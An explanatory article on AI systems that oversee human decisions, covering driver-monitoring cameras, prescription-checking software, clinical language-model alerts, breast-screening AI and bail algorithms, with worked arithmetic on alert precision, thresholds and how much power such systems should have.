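# AI systems that oversee human decisions: how they work, what the evidence shows and who should have the final say

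## What it means for an AI system to oversee a person

An AI system oversees a person when software checks that person's decisions or conduct and can warn, block, correct or report. Cameras in cars check whether drivers are watching the road, hospital software checks prescriptions before a pharmacy fills them, and banks use surveillance programs to monitor their traders' orders. Most writing on AI oversight concerns the opposite arrangement, in which people check machines. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, human overseers are expected to watch for anomalies, guard against over-reliance and be able to override or reverse what a system does, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The two arrangements often exist together, as they do in some cars now on sale.

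The owner's manual page for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes an AI system that oversees a person. The software steers, turns at junctions and changes lanes without asking for confirmation. The driver has to supervise it and can take over at any moment by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a button. The car also supervises the driver, using a cabin camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. The driver cannot switch this check off. A driver who keeps looking away gets a series of increasingly strong warnings. If the driver ignores them, the feature shuts down for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop. After five strikeouts, the feature is suspended for a week.

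The driver and the software can each stop the other, but only the driver is responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving cars with this kind of assistance, keeps responsibility with the driver throughout, even during manoeuvres that the system starts. It also explains that such cars need to monitor the driver because, as the assistance gets better, drivers trust it more and supervise it less closely. The monitoring is meant to keep drivers supervising the system.

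The same camera also works when the car is not automated, so that the human does the driving and the system only checks for distraction. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* starts once the person has driven above 20 km/h for a minute. The driver can turn the alerts off, but only for the current drive.

### Monitoring plus the power to intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. They succeed if harms become rarer or milder. Oversight requires both monitoring and intervention, so a camera that records a driver does not oversee the driver if nobody looks at the footage. A warning or a report to a supervisor is enough to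 count as intervention.

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, where someone watches the work and steps in. The layers are roles, so one person can fill both, as the Tesla driver does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users of chatbots and AI agents as being in a similar position, since providers tell them to check answers and agents prompt them to approve actions. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the overseers are always human, and software in the oversight layer only assists them. *Role reversal* is the change from people checking machines to software checking people's work, and the software that does the checking is the *overseeing system*.

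The definition of human oversight may not apply to AI systems that oversee people. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports an argument by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and intentions that suit the role. Langer and Sterz hold that this amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. Designers can give software the power to brake a car or block a prescription, and some of the knowledge, but they cannot make it morally responsible. If the argument is right, an AI system can only be part of an overseer, and a person or an organisation has to supply the rest.

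### What changes when the overseer is a machine

The plainest advantage of software as an overseer is that it does not tire, so it can check every case. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention on rare events for more than 30 minutes, and that the job gets harder as errors get rarer. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) covers a year at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where a rule-based system checked all 2,559,342 outpatient and emergency prescriptions and flagged 123,914. Chinese regulations make pharmacists primarily responsible for this kind of review, but the hospital's pharmacists looked at only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, partly because a case reached them only if the doctor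 had given a reason for disagreeing with the system and a pharmacist was online.

An automated system applies the same rules to every case, so a flaw in one rule affects every case that rule covers. For the first three months of that year, the Shanghai system flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of one nasal spray, mometasone furoate. In April the pharmacists rewrote the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the system flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been prescribing in much the same way all along, so the old rule had let through nearly all of these prescriptions, while a tired pharmacist would have missed some of them.

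An AI system that oversees a person works from recorded data, but much of what matters about a decision is never recorded. The UN driving rules acknowledge that monitoring picks up physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else may well go undetected. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians wrote up their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so the software had nothing to check while a correction was still easy. Penda had to coach them to change their routine and type during the visit so that the software could check their decisions in time.

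Missing data also makes disagreement between a person and an AI system hard to interpret. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may know something the algorithm does not, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites this problem to explain its choice to study tennis, where the only question is where the ball landed. Most work that people would like machines to check is more like the judge's decision, because the person may have information the machine lacks.

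An AI system also cannot be held responsible for what it does. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that AI has no legal personality in English law, so people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to an AI system but the system itself cannot. On that view, if software blocks a prescription and the patient is harmed by going without it, only a person or business could be liable. The Law Commission of England and Wales has warned that in some cases nobody would be, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

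### Before, during and after a decision

People use the word oversight for three arrangements that work differently: advice before a decision, monitoring during an activity and review after a decision.

With advice, the system makes a recommendation and the person then decides. There is no decision yet to check, so this is assistance rather than oversight in the strict sense. It matters here mainly because, as Almog and colleagues note, most of the empirical research on people and algorithms concerns it. With review, the person decides first and the system then checks the decision. In professional tennis from 2006, officials called a ball in or out without seeing any machine's assessment. A player could challenge the call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then reconstructed the landing point, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. If the reconstruction contradicted the call,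 the call was overturned in front of the crowd.

Studies of advice measure how much weight people give to a recommendation. Studies of review have to examine how people decide when they know their decision may be checked, so a finding about advice is weak evidence about review, and vice versa.

Monitoring suits continuous activities such as driving, where no single moment of decision exists. The boundary between monitoring and review can blur, and the clock is a poor guide to it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, writing about human overseers, propose a better test: can the intervention come before the decision takes effect? If an office holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after a check, the check can still prevent a mistake. A weekly audit of decisions already in force can only improve later ones. (Baum and Laux add an anticipatory kind of oversight,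 in which the overseer sets limits in advance. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use a related division for people overseeing AI agents: post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering.)

A system may have very little time to prevent a mistake. Penda first ran its check when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Korom and colleagues report that Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medication, and that it returned an answer in under three seconds on average. A later correction may not undo the mistake's effects. In tennis, overturning a wrong "out" call cannot bring back the interrupted rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

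Baum and Laux also distinguish a gate, which a process must pass to continue, from a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. If we apply this distinction to machines, the Shanghai software is a gate because every prescription has to pass through it, and the driver camera is a switch.

### Rules, trained models and language models

A fixed rule compares a record with a condition that somebody wrote down, such as a maximum dose for a child of a given age. It is easy to inspect, but it detects only the problems its author thought of, as the nasal spray example showed. Hawk-Eye uses sophisticated measurement, but it also applies a fixed rule, which is whether the ball touched the line.

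A trained model learns its rule from examples instead of having a person write it, and it typically returns a score. Gaube and colleagues describe software that marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. Somebody still has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. Its accuracy can also drift over time, so the software itself needs to be checked.

A language model reads ordinary text, including a clinician's notes, and follows written instructions. Penda has used both rules and language models. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its electronic records, and within a year adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality work was going on at the same time. The trees covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button.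 Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Because they chose when to use it, it was closer to a consultant than to an overseer. The January 2025 version runs on every visit and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

In that last version, how strict the check is depends on the wording of the instructions. Penda included worked examples so that missing vital signs would trigger red. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red too often at first, so Penda wrote a more lenient standard. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, and the design lets Penda replace it with another.

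These differences matter for reading the evidence, because much of it comes from rule-based systems. A hospital whose software gave doctors too many crude drug warnings has probably learned something about how doctors behave when software keeps interrupting them. That lesson should also apply to language models, but the hospital has learned little about how accurate a language model's warnings would be.

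### Why the arrangement is spreading

The data an AI system needs to oversee a person has become easier to collect, and in some places the equipment that collects it is compulsory. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that every new car sold in the EU must now have a distraction warning system, which makes cabin cameras and sensors standard equipment. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let assisted cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking on their own, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (ETSC, 2026). When the driver's hands are off the wheel, a camera is one of the few ways to tell whether the driver is paying attention. In clinics, the data comes from electronic records, and Penda's check would be impossible without the one Penda introduced in 2017.

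The models have also improved. Korom and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading language models often outperformed physicians on benchmarks, but that this had not yet produced measurable benefits in live care. Human reviewers are scarce. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, and clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one supervised year, provide most primary care in Kenya and handle every kind of complaint. No senior doctor is free to read each patient's file while the patient is still in the room.

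### The vocabulary of alerts

An *alert* is a signal from the overseeing system that a decision or behaviour may be wrong. An *override* happens when the person keeps the decision despite the alert, and the *override rate* is the share of alerts that people override.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 prescriptions, of which 40 contain a real error. It raises 60 alerts, 30 of them correct. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real errors that it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is 30 out of 60, or 50%; doctors call this the positive predictive value. The other 30 are *false alarms*, alerts about correct prescriptions. If doctors override 45 of the 60 alerts, the override rate is 75%. Only 30 alerts were false alarms, so at least 15 of those overrides left a real error in place.

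The *final say* is the power to settle a case when person and system disagree. At Penda the clinician always has it, even after a red alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system in Shanghai where it depended on the type of alert: doctors could ignore a reminder, had to revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and could not issue the prescription unrevised after a mandatory alert. In *arbitration*, a further reader or panel settles the disagreement. The Shanghai pharmacists nearly had this role. They could refuse a prescription after a warning, but the doctor could override the refusal by documenting a reason, and the prescription went through if a pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds.

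*Alert fatigue* is a lasting fall in appropriate responses after many alerts. A doctor who dismisses a false alarm is responding appropriately. *Automation bias* covers two mistakes: following a system when it is wrong, and missing a problem because the system was silent. The first version of Penda's system showed nothing when all was well, and clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way, so the designers added a green tick. The tick saves time, but a clinician who takes it as proof that the diagnosis is right is making the second mistake.

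In *shadow mode*, the system runs and records its alerts, but the people it checks don't see them. Penda ran its system this way for clinicians who did not yet have access, which let it count the red alerts they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red alert unresolved in only slightly fewer visits than clinicians who could not, although Penda's own reviewers found the red alerts generally of high quality.

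## Deciding when a machine's check is worth having

Suppose a person makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. An overseeing system flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct decisions. That gives 400 correct alerts and 950 false alarms. There are more false alarms because the person makes far more correct decisions than errors. The system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%.

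If software automatically reversed every flagged decision, it would correct 400 errors but create 950 new ones. With the 100 errors it never flagged, the total would rise from 500 to 1,050. If the person reviewed the alerts instead, they might fix 70% of the flagged errors (280) and wrongly reverse 4% of the correct decisions that were flagged (38). That would leave 120 flagged errors, 100 unflagged ones and 38 new ones, for a total of 258, just over half the original number.

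### The precision rule

When an alert automatically reverses a decision, each correct alert removes an error and each false alarm adds one. Errors therefore fall only if more than half of alerts are correct, which is a precision above one half.

For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as asking whether the system is more accurate than the person, because reversing every flagged decision replaces the person's answer with the system's whenever the two differ. In the example, the system's answers are wrong 1,050 times, which is more often than the person's. The system is still worth having, provided that somebody reviews its alerts.

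The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let M be the cost of leaving an error in place and W the cost of wrongly reversing a correct decision. Automatic reversal pays if right alerts × M is greater than false alarms × W, which rearranges to:

precision > W / (M + W)

If a missed error and a wrong reversal are equally harmful, the bar is 50%. If a missed error is nine times as bad, the bar drops to 10%. In the worked example, automatic reversal becomes worthwhile once a missed error is about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong reversal. The harms also depend on the direction of the change. Software that blocks prescriptions can only change an approval to a refusal, so M is the harm from taking a wrong drug and W is the harm from going without a right one. A system that flags mistakes in both directions needs a separate calculation for each.

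Having a person review the alerts further lowers the precision a check needs to be useful. If the reviewer fixes a share r of the real errors flagged and accepts a share g of the false alarms, and all errors count equally, the check reduces errors whenever its precision exceeds g / (r + g). With r at 70% and g at 4%, that threshold is 5.4%. Reviewing 1,350 alerts at two minutes each takes 45 hours and reduces errors by 242. The reviewer also overrides 76% of the alerts, so the override rate alone would make the check look like a failure.

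All of this depends on r being well above g. If the person cannot tell right alerts from false alarms, r equals g and the bar goes back up to one half. They would then do best to accept every alert if the precision is above one half and ignore every alert if it is below. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) similarly concludes that "considering" advice is counterproductive for a user who cannot recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong.

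### Rare errors and where to set the threshold

Precision depends heavily on how often the person is wrong. If p is the person's error rate, s the system's sensitivity and f the share of correct decisions it flags, then:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Cut the person's errors from 500 to 50 and leave the system alone. It now produces 40 right alerts and 995 false alarms, and precision falls from 30% to 4%. That is below the 5.4% bar, so even the careful reviewer of the first example now does more harm than good. The better the person, the harder it is to build a useful check on them. (Misconduct by traders is rarer still, which is a large part of the difficulty of market surveillance.)

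A trained system triggers an alert when its score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more errors. The table compares the original setting with a stricter one that flags 50% of errors and 1% of correct decisions. The figures are rounded to whole numbers and assume that the reviewer behaves the same way at both settings.

| Errors before the check | Threshold | Right alerts | False alarms | Precision | Errors after automatic reversal | Errors after review |
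|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Low | 400 | 950 | 30% | 1,050 | 258 |
| 500 | High | 250 | 95 | 72% | 345 | 329 |
| 50 | Low | 40 | 995 | 4% | 1,005 | 62 |
| 50 | High | 25 | 100 | 20% | 125 | 36 |

With 500 errors, the high threshold is better for automatic reversal and the low one is better for review. So choosing a threshold well requires knowing what will happen after an alert. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) made this point about alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants. Designers usually set an alarm to give the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. In the paper's model, the best setting for the alarm and operator together is different, and it depends on how much other work the operator has.

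Signal detection theory gives the exact best threshold for a detector acting alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, state it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if something were wrong than if nothing were. The detector should raise an alarm when this ratio is at least (1 − p) / p multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, where p is the error rate. With a 5% error rate and false alarms as bad as misses, the threshold is 19. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.

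This formula applies to the weakest case that still triggers an alert, whereas precision is an average over all alerts. A system with 72% precision may produce a group of alerts that are right only 30% of the time, and automatic reversal would work better without them.

*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied a scoring system to 2,257 breast-screening examinations that human readers had already recalled for further tests. With a very low cutoff, the system would have prevented 30.1% of the needless recalls, but sensitivity would have dropped from 96.7% to 91.1%. It would have missed about 17 more cancers and spared roughly 600 women a needless recall, or some 35 women for each cancer. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on M and W, which the data cannot determine.

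### A threshold that did not transfer

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another, even if the software ranks cases equally well in both. In NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel may arbitrate if they disagree. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software as a replacement for the second reader. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran it in shadow mode at 12 London sites, with thresholds based on older scans.

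After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Screening found cancer in about 0.8% of the women in the study, so at those rates no more than about 7% of the software's recalls could have been correct. The team had wanted the software's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's, so they raised the software's thresholds. Its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services, so the second service was still well outside the target.

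The software was still as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time on both the old and new scans. But the data had changed. The scans used to set the thresholds were about eight years old, and some clinics had since bought newer machines. In the older data, the software already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model, against 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective.

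The team had to adjust the thresholds by recall rate because it did not yet know which women had cancer, and some cancers missed at screening surface only years later. A recall rate counts alerts whether or not they are correct, so matching it to the human rate controls the workload but could remove the alerts that readers most need.

In the companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose that centre's threshold, and said it would do the same before any clinical launch in the NHS programme. The London results suggest that doing this once is not enough, since a new scanner can make the threshold unsuitable. Published results are a poor substitute for local testing because most studies test one algorithm at one site on one type of machine, as *AI performance varies considerably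 across mammography devices* points out.

### The errors the person actually makes

A system's sensitivity on all cases can be a very misleading guide to its value as a check. In Kelly and colleagues' larger study of past scans, the software flagged 91.3% of the cancers that NHS screening had found, but only 25.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds in women whom the readers had cleared. It marked the exact lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. Some interval cancers were probably invisible when the scan was taken, so no reader could have caught them all. Still, a hospital that used 91% in the arithmetic above, instead of the 25% for cancers its readers missed, would expect more than three times as many corrections as it could get.

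Finding a quarter of the missed cancers is still useful. In a simulation on the same scans, pairs of one human reader and the software found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found.

The value of a machine's check depends on how far its errors overlap with the person's. A system that made exactly the same mistakes as the person would never raise a useful alert, however accurate it was. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which deals with people checking AI, counts the cases where only the person is right as the opportunity and the cases where only the AI is right as the risk. When AI checks people, these are reversed, so in the 10,000-decision example the opportunity is the 400 cases where only the AI is right and the risk is the 950 where only the person is right. Both are wrong in another 100 cases. If their errors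 were unrelated, chance would produce only about 53 such cases, so this system tends to make some of the same mistakes as the person.

There is some evidence that language models share people's errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with forecasts from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of real-world questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Part of the correlation probably comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which would make both forecasters wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made it negative.

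Byun and Wilder also show why overlap matters more when a person does not know how reliable the system is. A person who knows exactly how reliable it is can benefit from any new information it provides. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of benefiting if their errors and the system's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, as long as the system's answers have a known minimum link to the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they can be sure of benefiting only when the system is good enough, and they are unreliable enough, to make up for the overlap.

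An AI that relies on evidence a person already has can even make that person's decisions worse. A doctor who has read a blood test may count it twice if an AI's warning is based on the same test. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. They define the AI's benefit as the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using it badly. When the overlap in information is moderate and the AI is weak, the loss exceeds the value of the added information, and the person would do better without the AI. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Wharton economist Alex Moehring suggested training systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using.

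### How much a second judge adds

Pairing a person with an alarm often brings only a small gain, even when their errors are unrelated. Meyer and Kuchar measure how well each one tells signal from noise using d′, the number of standard deviations between the average evidence when something is wrong and the average when all is well. If half of all cases are real problems, a detector with a d′ of 1 is right at most 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 at most 84%.

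They then computed the best d′ that a person and a yes-or-no alarm could reach together. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3, which raises 69% to 74%. If the person has 1 and the alarm 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08. If the alarm has 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A close approximation is:

combined d′ = √(H² + A² − 0.3 × H × A)

H is the person's d′ and A is the alarm's. The gain is largest when the person and the alarm are about equally good. These gains are upper limits because they assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the alarm's and that the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight.

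In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave too little weight to good alarms and too much to useless ones. Some kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the machine. In many cases, the person and the alarm together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Meyer and Kuchar add that an alarm may still be worth installing if it saves the operator effort. The participants saw the alarm before deciding, so people may behave differently when a system objects to a decision they have already made.

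In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which cases to give to people and which to AI. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, people without its help 68.9%, and people who saw its estimate and had the final say 72.3%. The people who saw the estimate gave it too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

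Dividing the cases between the software and people did better than any of these, with an accuracy of 74.9%. The software settled every statement it gave less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, and people settled the rest. People helped because they were right about 62% of the time on statements where the software was at fifty-fifty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people weren't shown the software's probability for these uncertain cases. Combining each person's estimate with the software's by a statistical formula gave 75.3%, so more elaborate ways of combining their judgments could add little.

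Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for a mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. Alone, it was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of cases would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Giving people the final say on everything would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to the newer model as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o. Fact-checking also favours the machine, since the evidence is public. A clinician who has examined the patient has information that the software lacks, so keeping that clinician involved could be much more valuable.

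*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further knowledge of how a person's predictions relate to a machine's, any rule for combining them will sometimes do worse than the weaker of the two unless it in effect always follows the same one. The exception it points to resembles a narrow kind of oversight, in which one party decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors.

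### When nobody learns the right answer

All these calculations need a count of the person's errors, and in some fields no such count exists. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether they would have returned to court, so nobody can tell whether an alert that the detention was a mistake was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that it also affects training, because a model trained on released defendants learns about the kind of people judges release. Lenders face a version of it too, since they see repayment only on loans that went ahead.

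One way around the problem is to compare lenient and strict judges. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, both see similar defendants. Researchers take the people whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known, and let an algorithm choose more of them to detain until it detains as many as a strict judge does. They then compare the results with the strict judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that such studies found algorithms better than some judges at reducing reoffending. But the method has no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, so researchers have to try different assumptions about them. *Man and machine* (2026) raises another difficulty, the omitted payoff problem, which is that a judge may have aims that the algorithm's score leaves out.

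Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes. If several judges would all detain a person, the researcher assumes that the person would have offended. This is a bad assumption for a system meant to catch judges' mistakes, because it counts any mistake the judges share as a correct decision. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that the way researchers treated missing outcomes could matter as much as the choice of model, or more. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) instead calculates a range of possible results, which is less satisfying but better reflects what the data can support.

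*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) gives firmer evidence from a trial that randomised whether a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or with a language model would have made decisions less accurate. This is one trial of one risk assessment tool, but it is a reason to be cautious about the more favourable results from comparing lenient and strict judges.

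Even a recorded answer may be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors by hand, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. As systems improve, more of their apparent false alarms will come from faulty official answers, and measured precision will understate true precision.

An overseeing system can also remove the evidence needed to judge it. If it blocks a prescription, nobody learns whether the patient would have come to harm, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. Shadow mode avoids this because decisions take effect as they would have without the system. An organisation should therefore measure the system's precision before the alerts go live. Afterwards, it can keep the figure up to date by withholding a random sample of low-risk alerts and tracking the outcomes.

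## Choosing how much power the system gets

An overseeing system can do anything from keeping a log to taking over the controls. More power makes people more likely to act on a correct alert, but it also makes the system's mistakes more harmful. The table lists six levels of power, from least to most.

| Level | Cost of a false alarm | Accuracy it calls for | Speed it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
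| Record only | A reviewer's time, and perhaps unfair suspicion | Low, if someone checks the case before acting on it | None |
| Notify | A glance | Low, but people stop looking if notices are rarely useful | In time to change the decision |
| Interrupt | Several seconds and a lost train of thought | Moderate, because every alert stops work | A few seconds at most, or people sit waiting |
| Demand a written reason | Up to a minute of typing | Moderate, or people type anything to get past | While the person still has the case in mind |
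| Block until a second person agrees | Delay, plus the second person's time | High wherever delay does harm | The second person has to answer before the delay matters |
| Correct or take over | The full harm of a wrong action | High enough to pass the precision rule for automatic reversal | Faster than a person could respond |

Hospitals have tried most of these levels, but they use the same names for different things. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a "soft stop" usually needs only an acknowledgement, while in *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* the doctor has to give a reason. Both use "hard stop" for an alert that prevents the order, but in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* it only means that the prescriber must respond before continuing. Anyone comparing results needs to check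 what the doctor had to do.

Alerts that interrupt have the best evidence. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, found that randomised trials supported only this kind. Studies of quieter alerts also reported good results, but none was a randomised trial.

A written reason can show why people disagree with the system. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They had apparently read the advice and had grounds to wait, so a later alert might have worked better.

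Whether a block is a good idea depends on how much a delay could harm the patient, since a duplicate blood test can usually wait but treatment often can't. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to order a duplicate of any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the scheme saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the cost of the doctors' time. A block on needless tests for the gut infection *C. difficile* also worked, with no reported harm from delayed testing, according to *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*. But the review of prescribing alerts mentions a near "hard stop" that delayed patients' treatment enough to matter clinically.

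### Three levels in one Shanghai hospital

The Shanghai hospital described earlier used three levels in one system: reminders that doctors could ignore, warnings that called for a revision or a written reason, and mandatory alerts that blocked the prescription until the doctor revised it. The software checked prescriptions against rules drawn from package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions, and the type of problem determined which level applied.

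After a warning, the doctor could proceed by giving a written reason if no pharmacist was online. If a pharmacist was online, they had 30 seconds to respond. No response counted as approval, and the doctor could overrule a refusal.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* counts how many flagged prescriptions the hospital never issued:

| Level | Flagged | Stopped | Share stopped |
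|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |
| All | 123,914 | 40,877 | 32.99% |

The hospital assigned the levels to different kinds of error, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to power alone. Alerts that a drug did not suit the diagnosis were mostly reminders, and doctors dropped only 1.7% of those prescriptions. Alerts about dose or frequency were mostly warnings, and 67.8% of those prescriptions were stopped. A doctor can easily correct a dose, but may have a good reason for choosing an unusual drug and would defend that choice at any alert level.

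The nasal spray mentioned earlier shows that the same amount of power can give very different results for different errors. The hospital's ordering software filled in a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays per nostril, the adult dose. The checking software had read this as two sprays in total, which is right for a young child. Once pharmacists fixed the mismatch, the system flagged the spray 17,729 times over the year, and doctors dropped or changed 85% of those prescriptions. Presumably most of them had simply left the default in place and had no reason to defend it. Most of these alerts must have been warnings, because doctors dropped or changed too few prescriptions at the other two levels to account for them. If all of them were warnings, doctors dropped or changed only about 43% of the prescriptions that drew other warnings.

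A fair test would randomly assign alerts for one kind of error to different levels. It would also need an independent standard for judging which alerts were right, because a block stops nearly everything it flags, whether or not the prescription was wrong. The study had no such standard and no data on what happened to patients.

The requirement for a second opinion was weak in practice. Doctors wrote reasons on 25,844 flagged prescriptions, but pharmacists received only 1,384 prescriptions to review. Of these, 295 timed out. Pharmacists approved 868 and disapproved 220, and doctors rejected 60 of the disapprovals. Approving a prescription when no pharmacist responds in time keeps the queue moving, but it removes the check when pharmacists are busiest. Refusing it would make patients wait, which is probably worth it for a dangerous drug combination but not for a slightly large pack of eye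 drops. The study similarly recommends mandatory alerts for drugs a patient must not take, warnings for doses, and reminders for low-risk problems.

### When the crew should have followed the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

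One air traffic controller was handling the airspace alone, covering two workstations, while his colleague rested in another room. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders and the controller's tapes. The crew obeyed within seven seconds. While they were descending, TCAS ordered them to climb, but they kept going down, and the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds later. They also ignored a later TCAS order to climb faster. The Boeing's crew had followed their own TCAS order to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

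The controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and he gave the Tupolev the wrong position for the other plane. TCAS had better information, but its instructions work only if both crews follow them. In a passage of *Investigation Report May 2004* quoted on a pilots' forum, Germany's accident investigators concluded that the only acceptable procedure was to obey TCAS without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

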